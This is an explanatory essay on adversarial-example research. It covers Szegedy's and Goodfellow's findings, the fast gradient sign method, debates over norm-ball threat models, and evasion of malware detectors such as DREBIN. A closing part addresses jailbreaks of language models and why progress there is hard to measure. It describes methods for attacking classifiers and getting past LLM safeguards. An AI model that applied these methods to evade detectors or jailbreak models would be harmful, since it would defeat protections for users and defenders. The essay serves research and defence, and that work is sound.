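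Digits altered to fool one kind of model fooled other kinds at very different rates. The lightly penalised linear model misclassified 38.2% of the digits altered for the network with 200 units per layer, but the autoencoder model misclassified only 2.7% of them. The two sigmoid networks misclassified 2% and 3.9% of the digits altered for that linear model.

The surrogate attacks on PDF detectors had already transferred between models trained on different data, and with more success. Szegedy's group added transfer between models of different design, which others soon studied on a much larger scale.

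### Accurate and surrounded by errors

It is puzzling that a network that generalises well should fail on images that people can't distinguish from the ones it gets right. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable but dense, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Every point on the number line has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, yet a point picked at random will almost certainly not be rational. In the same way, a test set might contain no such errors even though every image in it had one close by. Shalizi's reading group similarly concluded that a network could be wrong on a dense set of improbable images without its error rate rising at all, because an error rate is an average over the images that actually occur.

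Within a year, one of the discoverers of adversarial examples helped to refute the first explanation of them, which was that they lie in isolated pockets. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved a digit steadily further in one adversarial direction and recorded the network's scores. The wrong answers formed long continuous stretches rather than isolated points. They also argued that if errors occurred only at very precise locations, there would be no reason to expect different networks to share them, let alone to agree on the wrong label. These findings left intact the observation that errors lie close to ordinary images.

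Szegedy's group had also calculated, for each layer of AlexNet, an upper limit on how much it can magnify a change to its input. Multiplying these limits together gives a limit for the whole network, which is large enough to permit the failures. Shalizi found this "not very persuasive" as an answer. The objection has some merit, because we can infer little about what happens near a particular photograph from a limit that holds for all inputs.

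### What the earlier work had not reported

The clearest novelty is that many changes, each too small to see, can add up to a wrong answer. Security researchers had mostly studied attacks in which changing a few heavily weighted words was enough to fool the classifier, and their remedy was to spread the weight more evenly. An attack that changes every pixel doesn't need any feature to be heavily weighted.

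The discovery that nearly every natural image is very close to one that the network misclassifies was also new, though only in part. Attacks on PDF detectors had already shown that almost any malicious file could pass as harmless if a few keywords were changed. But attackers benefited only from making malicious files look harmless, so few people had reason to ask whether harmless files were equally close to looking malicious. With photographs, researchers found errors close to whatever image they chose.

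Researchers could also find adversarial examples for whatever label they chose. A spam filter has two classes, so an attacker has only one wrong answer to aim for, but AlexNet had a thousand classes. It labeled altered images of very different things "ostrich", so its errors could not be explained as confusion between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. The problem has lasted. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three current chatbots describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

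Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, have since tried to measure how much room each class takes up. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with each photograph stored as 3,072 numbers. Their network classified 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but none when an attacker could change each number by up to 8/255. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that the image was, say, a cat, and repeated this many times with fresh noise. The resulting "cats" varied in about 3,060 independent directions, whereas real photographs of a class vary substantially in about ten. If a class extends in almost every direction, any image will be close to it. In a simplified model that replaced the network's classes with ellipsoids,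 the squared distance from a random point to the class fell from about 500 for a class with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

The figure of 3,060 may mostly reflect the fact that almost any noise image is close to one the network labels "cat". Each sample began as noise, which already varies in every direction, and the gradient steps may have changed it very little. That closeness is still striking in a network that classifies 19 out of 20 ordinary photographs correctly.

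The accuracy of deep networks is the next argument that their weakness was a new discovery, but the older field again had a comparable case. Šrndić and Laskov's decision tree for detecting malicious PDFs did well in the laboratory and was still easy to evade. However, the tree relied on a file's structure, which is only a proxy for malice, so an attacker could mislead it with false evidence by adding harmless-looking paths to a malicious file. The changes that made AlexNet misclassify images as ostriches contained no evidence of an ostrich that a person would recognise.

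The result from Szegedy's group was also interesting without an attacker, such as a spammer, because it was about what a network has learned. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels but had "built a Potemkin village" that works on naturally occurring data. They were especially disappointed because many computer vision researchers were using networks' internal features to judge how similar two images look, which makes little sense if two images that look identical can have very different features.

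Shalizi was less inclined to blame the network. Training rewards it for doing well on images like those in the training set, but there are large gaps around each of those images, and nothing in training rewards the network for behaving smoothly within them. It may therefore be "doing exactly what it's designed to do". On either reading, the result bears on learning from examples in general, and earlier papers had not described evasion in those terms.

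ICLR (2024), the conference where the paper appeared, named it runner-up in *ICLR 2024 Test of Time Award* and said it "helped spawn the area of adversarial attacks". ICLR defines these as attempts to fool a neural network. The credit is fair under that definition, but under a wider one it would leave out almost ten years of work on spam and malware.

### The linear model in the same table

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the second view comes from the paper itself. On MNIST, the linear model with light weight decay failed at an average change of 0.062, and the two sigmoid networks failed at 0.058 and 0.065. The linear model had no hidden layers but was about as fragile as the networks, so depth can't be what made the digits so easy to alter. Goodfellow and colleagues complained a year later that people often took the results for a flaw of deep networks in particular, "even though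 linear classifiers have the same problem".

Later theory also counts somewhat against the idea that the failures come entirely from what networks learn, because networks that have learned nothing can be fragile too. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) analyses convolutional networks with random weights; AlexNet is also a convolutional network. It proves that, with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step can flip the answer for a typical input x with a change of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. For a photograph with 150,528 values, √d is 388, so apart from a constant factor the change is about a quarter of one per cent of ‖x‖. A random linear classifier requires a change of the same order. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth units, whereas AlexNet's units are not smooth,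 and it doesn't cover how training alters the size of the change needed.

Depth may still contribute to the weakness. Biggio and Roli describe an attack on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which used a deep network to turn pictures into features and a support vector machine to sort those features into 28 kinds of object. In one example, the attack made the system classify a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup. When the attack could make larger changes, the network's features for an altered picture became indistinguishable from those of the target object, so no classifier using only those features could have told the two apart, although the picture itself still looked nothing like the target. Biggio and Roli connect this with the instability of what the deep network had learned.

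The linear row weakens the claim about imperceptible changes much less. Szegedy's group measured it, so it belongs to the same finding, which it extends from deep networks to other models trained on pixels. Lowd and Meek had measured changes by counting words, and Biggio and colleagues had set a limit on the changes and lowered the score as far as they could within it. Neither group had asked how little one could change an input that people judge by looking at it. Shalizi noticed that the comparison with other methods was incomplete and wrote that "someone should try this for a support vector machine". Biggio and colleagues had tried something similar with their altered image of a 3, but they had not looked for the smallest change.

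The linear row also concerns digits, where the changes are visible. Andrej Karpathy tried photographs in *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015), training a linear softmax model on 1.2 million of them, each reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. To make the model classify a picture as a goldfish, one adds a small fraction of the goldfish weights to the picture. With little weight decay, the altered pictures were virtually indistinguishable from the originals, and the model was 100% confident in the wrong class. Karpathy concluded that the flaw is not specific to deep learning, which seems right as far as the existence of such errors goes.

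But Karpathy's best linear model labelled only 3% of photographs correctly. The right label was among its top five guesses about 10% of the time, compared with more than 80% for AlexNet. Another error from such an inaccurate model would hardly have surprised anyone, as Karpathy more or less concedes. The result could be surprising only if the model was good at recognising photographs, and in 2013 the models that were good at this were deep networks.

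## The view that imperceptible changes are the wrong problem

An image classifier that fails after an invisible change has a real fault, but an attacker may have no use for that fault. The spammers of 2004 added words that every recipient could read, and cared only that the advertisement survived. When photographs became the standard test case, many researchers stopped asking what an attacker would do and began asking how small a change could cause an error. Critics think the new question has little to do with security, although many papers on it gave security as their reason.

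The critics come from both lines of research. Biggio and Roli belong to the older one. Gilmer, Adams and three colleagues, including Goodfellow, made the case at greater length in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Goodfellow had worked on the 2013 paper about images and had helped make small changes the usual test.

### How the question changed

Gilmer and colleagues looked at papers that propose defences against small changes and found that well over fifty used the same rules, often without stating them. The attacker receives an input x with the true label y, drawn at random from the same source as the training data. The attacker may add any change δ whose norm is at most ε, and looks for the most damaging one:

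maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss for the true label, and p specifies the norm. The inputs within distance ε of x form a "norm ball". The defence's score is usually its accuracy on test inputs after this attack, at one value of ε.

The 2013 attack on PDF detectors also limited how much a file could change, but the limit represented a drawback for the attacker, such as a larger file. A separate rule against removing keywords kept the file working. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, each change carried a penalty, and the spammer gave up when the penalties exceeded the gain. The rules for image attacks allow any change inside the ball without penalty and forbid all others, however much an attacker might gain from them.

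Biggio and Roli also object to using the smallest change that produces an error as a test of security. They accept that method for measuring how sensitive networks are, which was Szegedy and colleagues' purpose, but consider it too gentle for testing security. An attacker who can add fifty keywords to a file has no reason to stop at seven just because seven are enough to evade the detector. As in the 2013 attack, adding the rest can push the file further past the decision boundary, where a small adjustment to the detector won't catch it.

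The rules for attacks on image networks already answer this objection, at least in part, because they also let the attacker do as much damage as possible within a set limit on changes to the image. By 2018, many researchers were therefore attacking image networks much as the older field had attacked its classifiers, except that their limit no longer reflected how hard a change was for an attacker to make or what the attacker had to preserve.

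Biggio and Roli also recommend testing classifiers at more than one budget, using a security evaluation curve that plots accuracy as the permitted change grows. If one classifier is more accurate than another on ordinary inputs but loses accuracy faster under attack, their curves show the budget at which the second overtakes the first. The average smallest change needed to cause an error does not show this, because it leaves out how many inputs fail at each budget.

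Their tests on the vision system of the iCub robot show why the range of changes tested matters. They gave one classifier a rule for rejecting pictures whose features lay far from those of any training example. The rule helped against small changes but caused some extra mistakes on ordinary pictures. It was useless against changes large enough to give a picture the features of the target object, so a researcher who tested only small changes would have reported a successful defence.

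### What a budget allows

Even someone who does want the changes to be invisible has to be careful with norms. The altered digit of 2013 had a budget of 5,000 grey levels in total. An attacker who spreads this evenly over the image's 784 pixels changes each by about 6 levels out of 255, which is hard to see. An attacker who concentrates it can turn about 20 pixels from black to white, which nobody would miss. These are the sizes of the two changes, in grey levels:

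| Norm | Spread over 784 pixels | Concentrated in about 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| l1 (total change) | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| l2 (ordinary distance) | 179 | 1,129 |
| l-infinity (largest change) | 6.4 | 255 |

The two changes have the same l1 norm, but their l-infinity norms differ by a factor of 40. An l1 budget favours concentrated changes against a linear classifier, so the 2013 alterations were visible partly because Biggio and colleagues chose that norm. Their visibility doesn't show that the classifier could withstand fainter changes.

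An l-infinity budget has the opposite bias. A common budget for the same digits lets every pixel change by up to 0.3 of the full range, or about 76 grey levels. Across the whole image, that adds up to almost 60,000 levels, 12 times the 2013 total. The attacker can turn the whole black background grey but can't turn even one black pixel white.

Gilmer and colleagues also give the example of shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one in any of these norms. Raising ε doesn't fix the problem, because the larger ball also includes pictures that look obviously different. In Goodfellow's comparison of digits, the closest 4 and 9 are about 722 grey levels apart in l2. An l2 ball large enough to allow 20 flipped pixels could therefore contain a genuine example of another digit, and a classifier would be right to change its answer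 there.

### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues propose to start from what the attacker may submit. They distinguish five cases, and ask anyone who studies one of them for the sake of security to name at least one real system where it applies. Their own examples are sketches:

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
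| Content-preserving change | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look real to a person | A disguise for an entrance watched by both cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still advertises, malware that still works |
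| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A mask or picture that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated match are on the attacker's side, so they will put up with cropping or a large border, and pirates do use such tricks. A spammer has even more freedom, because the spam need not resemble any original message.

For the first row, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service that someone would want to attack and that could only be attacked with an undetectable change. They found none that convinced them. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't make an invisible change will usually settle for a visible one.

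They then examined the scenarios used to motivate research on small changes. In the most common one, an attacker alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker who wants a crash could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model, in any light. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate, and would prefer it to a subtle pattern because a person may review the photograph. Malware writers have no reason to start from a random file in the defender's collection and change as little of it as possible.

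In a simpler attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences they reviewed made models less accurate on ordinary inputs, which made this attack easier.

Goodfellow disagreed with the others on this point, as the paper notes. He thought the share of inputs that a model gets wrong matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find errors, repeat them at will and reuse them against other models. Some gradient attacks produce such errors almost every time, although these errors make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible inputs. He wanted designers to estimate how often attackers will be present. In one comparison he cites, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow seems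 to be right about the pirate, who has to get one particular match past the filter and can't benefit from its errors on other matches. The test set attack suits someone who only needs some prohibited picture to get through.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a less restrictive rule on the best defence then available for MNIST digits, which Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Nobody had yet broken it within that limit. Gilmer's team altered only background pixels more than two steps from any bright part of the digit, and the defended model failed on every image. They then drew a line across each digit in a random direction, without using any knowledge of the model, and it misclassified half of the digits within six attempts.

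A person can still read a digit with a line through it. A white line one pixel wide, running straight across the image, changes the pixel values by at most 7,140 grey levels in total, about an eighth of what the defence's budget allows. The defence failed because of how the change was distributed across the pixels, rather than its total size. Madry and colleagues did not claim to protect against lines, so this doesn't refute their result, but it does suggest that success against the changes a defence covers may count for little against other changes.

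### Malware that still has to run

Photographs are also unusual because an attacker can set every pixel separately. A malware detector usually works only from a list of features, such as the permissions a program requests. An attacker may calculate a list that would evade the detector but find that no working program has those features.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) worked out what follows from this in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The attacker applies a series of transformations to the program itself rather than to its features, and the attack must meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to carry out the transformations automatically. The modified program must still do what the original did and look plausible to someone who inspects it. The changes must also survive routine processing, such as the removal of code that never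 runs.

Meeting these conditions alters features that the attacker didn't mean to touch. To add a call to some function, for example, one also has to supply valid parameters and import whatever the function depends on. If x is the original feature list and δ* the change that the attacker wanted, the detector receives:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η

Pierazzi and colleagues call η the side-effect features. These don't follow the gradient, so they may help or hurt the attacker, and in general nobody can calculate their effect in advance. This gives the attacker another reason to aim for a confident error. A program whose planned features put it only just on the harmless side may cross back to the malicious side once it has been made to work, and a larger margin makes this less likely.

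They tested the idea on DREBIN, a linear support vector machine that detects Android malware from the presence or absence of features such as permissions and web addresses. Their attacker knew everything about the detector. The attack takes working code from harmless apps, along with whatever that code needs to run, and transplants it into the malicious app. It only adds code, to avoid damaging the malicious part. They used a collection of 170,000 apps and also attacked a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, the remedy spam researchers had proposed before 2010. They evaded both versions, and producing an altered app took a few minutes on average.

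The hardening forces the attacker to change more features, but this is less of an obstacle when an automatic transplant can add many features with little extra effort. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore consider a cap on the number of changed features less relevant for attacks on real programs.

They prove that an attack on the program can exist only if there is an attack on the feature list that respects the limits real programs impose on features. Research on feature lists therefore matters, and their results do not support the stronger claim that attacks by calculation are relevant only in the laboratory. However, the theorem doesn't justify restricting attacks to small norm balls, because a malware writer can make changes that fall outside the ball without breaking the program.

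### What attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines whether anyone outside a laboratory attacks classifiers in this way. The group, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, collected all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% concentrated on images and 80% used standard benchmark data. Images had thus become the usual case even among security researchers.

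In the slides for a talk on their work, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of failures of AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They also obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 web pages and referred them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Among a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

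This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both sources can miss successful attacks. The 9,000 pages were ones that the detector classified with low confidence. An attacker who succeeded as Biggio and Roli describe would make the detector classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never reach the experts. The database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and understood. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that a defender may find it hard to tell an attack from an input that is merely new. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

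Interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139 found cases of evasion in practice, though it did not seem frequent. Kathrin Grosse presented the results at a 2022 seminar, which Biggio, Carlini and colleagues wrote up in *Security of Machine Learning*.

Apruzzese and colleagues have better evidence about what a skilled attacker would choose. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so ranking by time would have changed the order. Research papers often count queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues found that none of the 88 measured the attacker's working time.

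Counting queries has other problems. Lowd and Meek could treat 60,000 test messages as affordable because spam was cheap to send. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a query hurts the attacker more if the system recognises it as bad, because this triggers further security checks. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers and doesn't give the sender an immediate verdict. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including repeated queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on image classifiers work less well against real cloud services than published success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries would suggest.

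Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the costly part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark, rather than the calculation. Berlin also asks why a company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many other attacks already get through.

The position had changed little by 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, calls gradient attacks a powerful research tool but impractical against such systems, and repeats that there is no concrete evidence of an intruder using them. An attacker may still exploit the same weakness without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random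 changes and keeps the best, rather than using gradients to choose them. If this works, defenders are not safe just because real attackers don't use gradients.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) asked when protection is worth paying for, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy A, that a share p of its inputs are attacks, and that a robust model would be less accurate by z. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model and that the robust one makes no more errors under attack than it does otherwise. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even at:

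z = pA

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, before counting the cost of training it. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building one and suggest changing the rest of the system instead.

The advice depends heavily on the assumed costs. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model can lose about 48 percentage points and still break even under the same calculation. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that won't help recover it. So their calculation supports the critics for most uses of machine learning, but much less clearly for fraud or malware, where the older field began.

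### The case for the norm ball

Researchers who work with norm balls can accept most of this criticism, because the rules were never meant to describe real attackers. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the rules as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems.

Limiting changes to imperceptible ones has the considerable advantage of making classifiers easy to evaluate. Testing a classifier on a new image requires knowing the right answer. An image close enough to a labelled photograph shows the same thing and can be given the same label, so a computer can create and mark any number of test images without a person looking at them. "Preserves the content" has no definition that a computer can check in this way. A person or another network has to judge each case, and that network may be open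 to the same attacks.

A precise rule also lets people check one another's work. Two groups that use the same data, norm and ε can compare their defences directly, and a third can show that either is wrong just by finding images within ε of the originals that the model misclassifies. Comparing a defence against pirated boxing matches with one against disguises is much harder.

Another argument is that robustness inside the ball is a minimum requirement. A change that nobody can see leaves the content as it was, so an attacker who may make any content-preserving change may also make that one. A model that fails inside a small ball therefore fails under the more realistic rule as well. This is sound for images, provided that the ball is small enough. But it shows only that passing the test is necessary, not that the test is the best place to start. The model that withstood changes of 0.3 per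 pixel failed on every altered background, so a model that passes the test may still be far from robust under the more realistic rule.

Security researchers can add that defenders should not count on an attacker's ignorance or laziness. They usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works, because secrets leak. If an attack is possible and takes little computation, criminals who now have easier options may start using it when those options are closed. This is a good reason to study strong attackers, but not to limit them to small changes.

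The last argument for measuring robustness applies even when there is no attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, points out that a model can outperform people on ordinary inputs yet do no better than random guessing after small changes that would hardly affect a person. Such a model must make decisions very differently from people. On this view, robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses.

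Gilmer and colleagues don't dispute that. They criticize papers that claim to improve security, and suggest presenting the rest as contributions to machine learning. They also exempt earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion. One of the spam papers they mention limits how many features an attacker may change. This limit is mathematically much like the image rules, but the paper gives a realistic reason for it. They therefore object to limits without a reason, not to norms in general.

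The hope that the toy problem would lead to solutions for harder ones has been borne out less. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that by 2018 the best methods essentially trained the model on the measure used to test it, and that the benefits did not seem to extend to other kinds of change. Apruzzese and colleagues object that this assessment draws mostly on computer vision and on papers from before 2018, but the later evidence is not much more encouraging.

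### Language models have no norm ball

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who have spent years testing defences, are among the four researchers behind that later evidence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that even the toy problem of small changes to images remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they keep that verdict in the 2026 version. But they think the problems researchers have since moved on to are worse.

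These concern large language models, which produce text in answer to almost any request. A "jailbreak", for example, is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. The attacker can write anything, so jailbreaks belong in the last row of Gilmer and colleagues' table. In that sense the field has turned, as the critics wanted, to attackers who are not limited to small changes.

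For language models, there is also no longer a reason to restrict attacks to a ball around an original input. Image researchers used the ball to ensure that an altered picture of a cat still showed a cat, since turning it into a picture of a dog is not an attack. A developer who wants a language model never to give instructions for building a bomb wants this to hold whatever the user types, so there is no original input for the attack to stay close to.

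Rando and colleagues describe what researchers lost along with it:

- They can no longer say exactly what counts as success. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so many studies let another language model judge the answers, and that judge makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack. It isn't even clear which inputs are attacks, since a model that obeys a request to repeat a harmful sentence has revealed nothing new.
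- They have no reliable way to search for the worst input. Text changes in whole words or word fragments, so gradients give less guidance than they do for pixels, and people still find better attacks than the automatic methods do.
- They often can't repeat an experiment, because companies update their models without announcing it.

The attacker may also have more power. Some studies let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier, since anyone who could retrain it could train it to be wrong.

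The norm ball therefore served research better than its critics allowed. Research on small changes produced no general solution, but people could tell that it had failed. Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of work on language models could pass without anyone knowing whether the models had become more secure. They accept that demonstrating an attack on a real system is useful when the harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend small formal problems, as the norm ball was for images. They see little hope for the vague problems if researchers can't make progress on the precise ones.

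They also report the opposing view, that the work looks harder because researchers are at last facing real security problems. The two views are compatible, because a problem can be the right one to study and still be defined too loosely for anyone to measure progress on it. Gilmer and colleagues still allowed for limits on attackers, but wanted those limits drawn from a particular system. They also suggested testing defences on kinds of alteration that the designers had not trained against. This approach would keep some of the precision that language-model research has given up.

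### Evidence that would settle the dispute

People who study small changes to learn how networks work and people who want to stop malware have different aims, and no experiment can show which aim is right, but one could test the critics' claim about security. Researchers could train three malware or phishing detectors with the same accuracy on ordinary inputs: one without any protection, one hardened against changes within a norm ball, and one hardened against the tricks that criminals already use. They would then pay experienced attackers to get working malware or phishing pages past each detector, and record the hours, queries and money spent. If the norm-ball detector took much more effort to evade than the unprotected one, the critics would be wrong about its value. If it took no more effort, failure inside a norm ball would be a poor guide to the danger from real attackers.

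The existing results tend to support the critics. An attacker needed only minutes to get an app past the hardened version of DREBIN, and random lines defeated the best defence for digit classifiers. But the attacker on DREBIN knew everything about it, nobody had anything to gain from fooling a digit classifier, and neither experiment measured how much human effort the defence would add for an attacker.

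To find out whether criminals already use gradients, researchers would have to look at what detectors let through. They could take a random sample of the files or pages that a working detector confidently accepted, have experts identify the malicious ones, and compare those with earlier versions of the same attack. If the differences between versions follow the gradient of a similar model much more closely than handmade changes do, someone probably calculated them. Security companies have the data to do this.

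Confirming the hope that work on the toy problem would help elsewhere requires a method that researchers developed inside a norm ball and that later protected a system from attackers outside it. Developers of language models do now train them on known attacks, which Rando and colleagues call adversarial training. But this practice resembles the retraining of spam filters in 2005 at least as closely as it resembles training inside a norm ball, because the developers collect attacks that have already worked and have no formal limit within which to search for the worst one.

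## Whether linear models and deep networks fail for the same reason

By 2005, anyone who knew a linear spam filter's weights could calculate by hand which words would get a message past it. If deep networks fail for the same reason, researchers could have used similar arithmetic to predict the misclassified photographs years before anyone saw one. The older theory could have predicted much less if the networks fail because of something they learn. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests, a linear digit classifier was about as fragile as the networks, which suggests a common cause but doesn't identify it. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a cause that requires only a linear score and many features.

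### Many small changes

Suppose that an attacker may change each feature of an input x by at most ε. If η is the whole change, the new score is:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Feature i contributes wᵢηᵢ to the shift. The attacker gets the most out of it by moving it up by ε if its weight is positive and down by ε if its weight is negative, which gives ε|wᵢ|. The largest possible shift is therefore:

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

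If an attacker changes each of a linear model's n inputs by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by εmn. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With an average weight of 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, a tenth of the way from black to white, the shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. That is enough to raise a logistic regression's confidence in a class from 12% to 88%. Changing three pixels of average weight from black to white shifts the score by only 0.15. If each pixel instead goes up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.14.

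Goodfellow's group point out that image files usually store eight bits per pixel, so they discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should ignore changes that small, but a linear one adds them up across the whole image. The group call this "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint signal that happens to match its weights even when much stronger signals are present.

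Spam researchers used the same formula for the score but set a different limit on the attacker. A word is either in a message or not, so an attacker can't change a feature by a small amount. Lowd and Meek therefore counted the words that an attacker added. An attacker who may change k words gains at most the sum of the k most useful weights, however many other features the filter has. Their filters had almost 290,000 features, far more than an image of a digit has pixels, but a spam message that used them all would have been little more than a list of words.

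The two budgets call for opposite kinds of classifier. For a fixed l2 norm, spreading the weight evenly makes the largest weight as small as possible and the l1 norm as large as possible. Spam researchers were working on even weights as a remedy before 2010, but the larger l1 norm means that, other things being equal, even weights make an image classifier as easy as possible to beat with a faint change to every pixel.

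### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single vector w, but it has a gradient at every input. Goodfellow and colleagues treat the training loss J as if it were linear around the image and take the step that would be best if it were:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the correct label. The sign function replaces each component of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. This fast gradient sign method requires one backward pass through the network, whereas Szegedy's group had run a long search for each image. On one photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an eight-bit image can record, changed the classification given by GoogLeNet, a leading image network of 2014.

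They expected this because network designers deliberately choose units that behave almost linearly, which makes networks easier to train. A ReLU, the most common unit, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Even designers who use sigmoids try to keep them in the middle of their range, where the curve is nearly straight.

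For logistic regression the method is exact. A model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the digits wrong at an ε of 0.25. These are the results for models with ten classes:

| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
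| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

An ε of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, so the changes to the digits are visible, although people can still read the digits easily. The results are therefore poor evidence about imperceptible changes but better evidence about linearity. If the maxout network's loss curved sharply, the gradient at the original digit would poorly predict the loss a quarter of the pixel range away, and one large step would seldom cause a misclassification.

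A more direct test is whether different models make the same mistakes. Goodfellow's group took digits altered to fool the maxout network and gave them to the linear softmax model and the RBF network. When the softmax model also misclassified a digit, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. The group concluded that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, which learns much the same weights whichever examples it is trained on.

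The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% supports this, but 54.3% is also high, since a random choice among nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes this agreement to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. The agreement could also come from the digits themselves, because almost any classifier would probably mistake a 4 for a 9 more easily than for a 0. The paper acknowledges that linearity doesn't explain all the shared mistakes.

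The errors also seem to be common to different networks. Twelve maxout networks that started from different random weights and voted together misclassified 91.1% of the digits altered to fool the whole group and 87.9% of those altered to fool only one member.

### Low confidence is not security

The RBF network was the exception. Like the RBF kernel, each of its units gives an output that falls towards zero with distance from a centre, so the network is confident only about inputs near a centre. A linear score, by contrast, keeps growing as an input moves in the right direction, however strange the input becomes. When the attack moved digits away from the centres, the RBF network got 55.4% of them wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. On images of random noise, which belong to no class, it never gave any digit a probability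 above one half, while the maxout network did so for 98.35% of them.

Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when they misclassify adversarial examples. That is useful if a person can review the low-confidence cases. It is much less useful in a malware detector whose units respond to known malware, because the attacker wants the detector to have low confidence that a file is malicious. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system could also lower the network's confidence on every input, which is an availability attack in the 2006 taxonomy.

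The test was also not tailored to the target. The fast gradient sign method raises the loss for the right class, and moving the input away from that class's centre is enough to do this. An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer would instead move the input towards the centre of another class. The mimicry term in the 2013 attack on PDF detectors worked in much the same way against an RBF machine.

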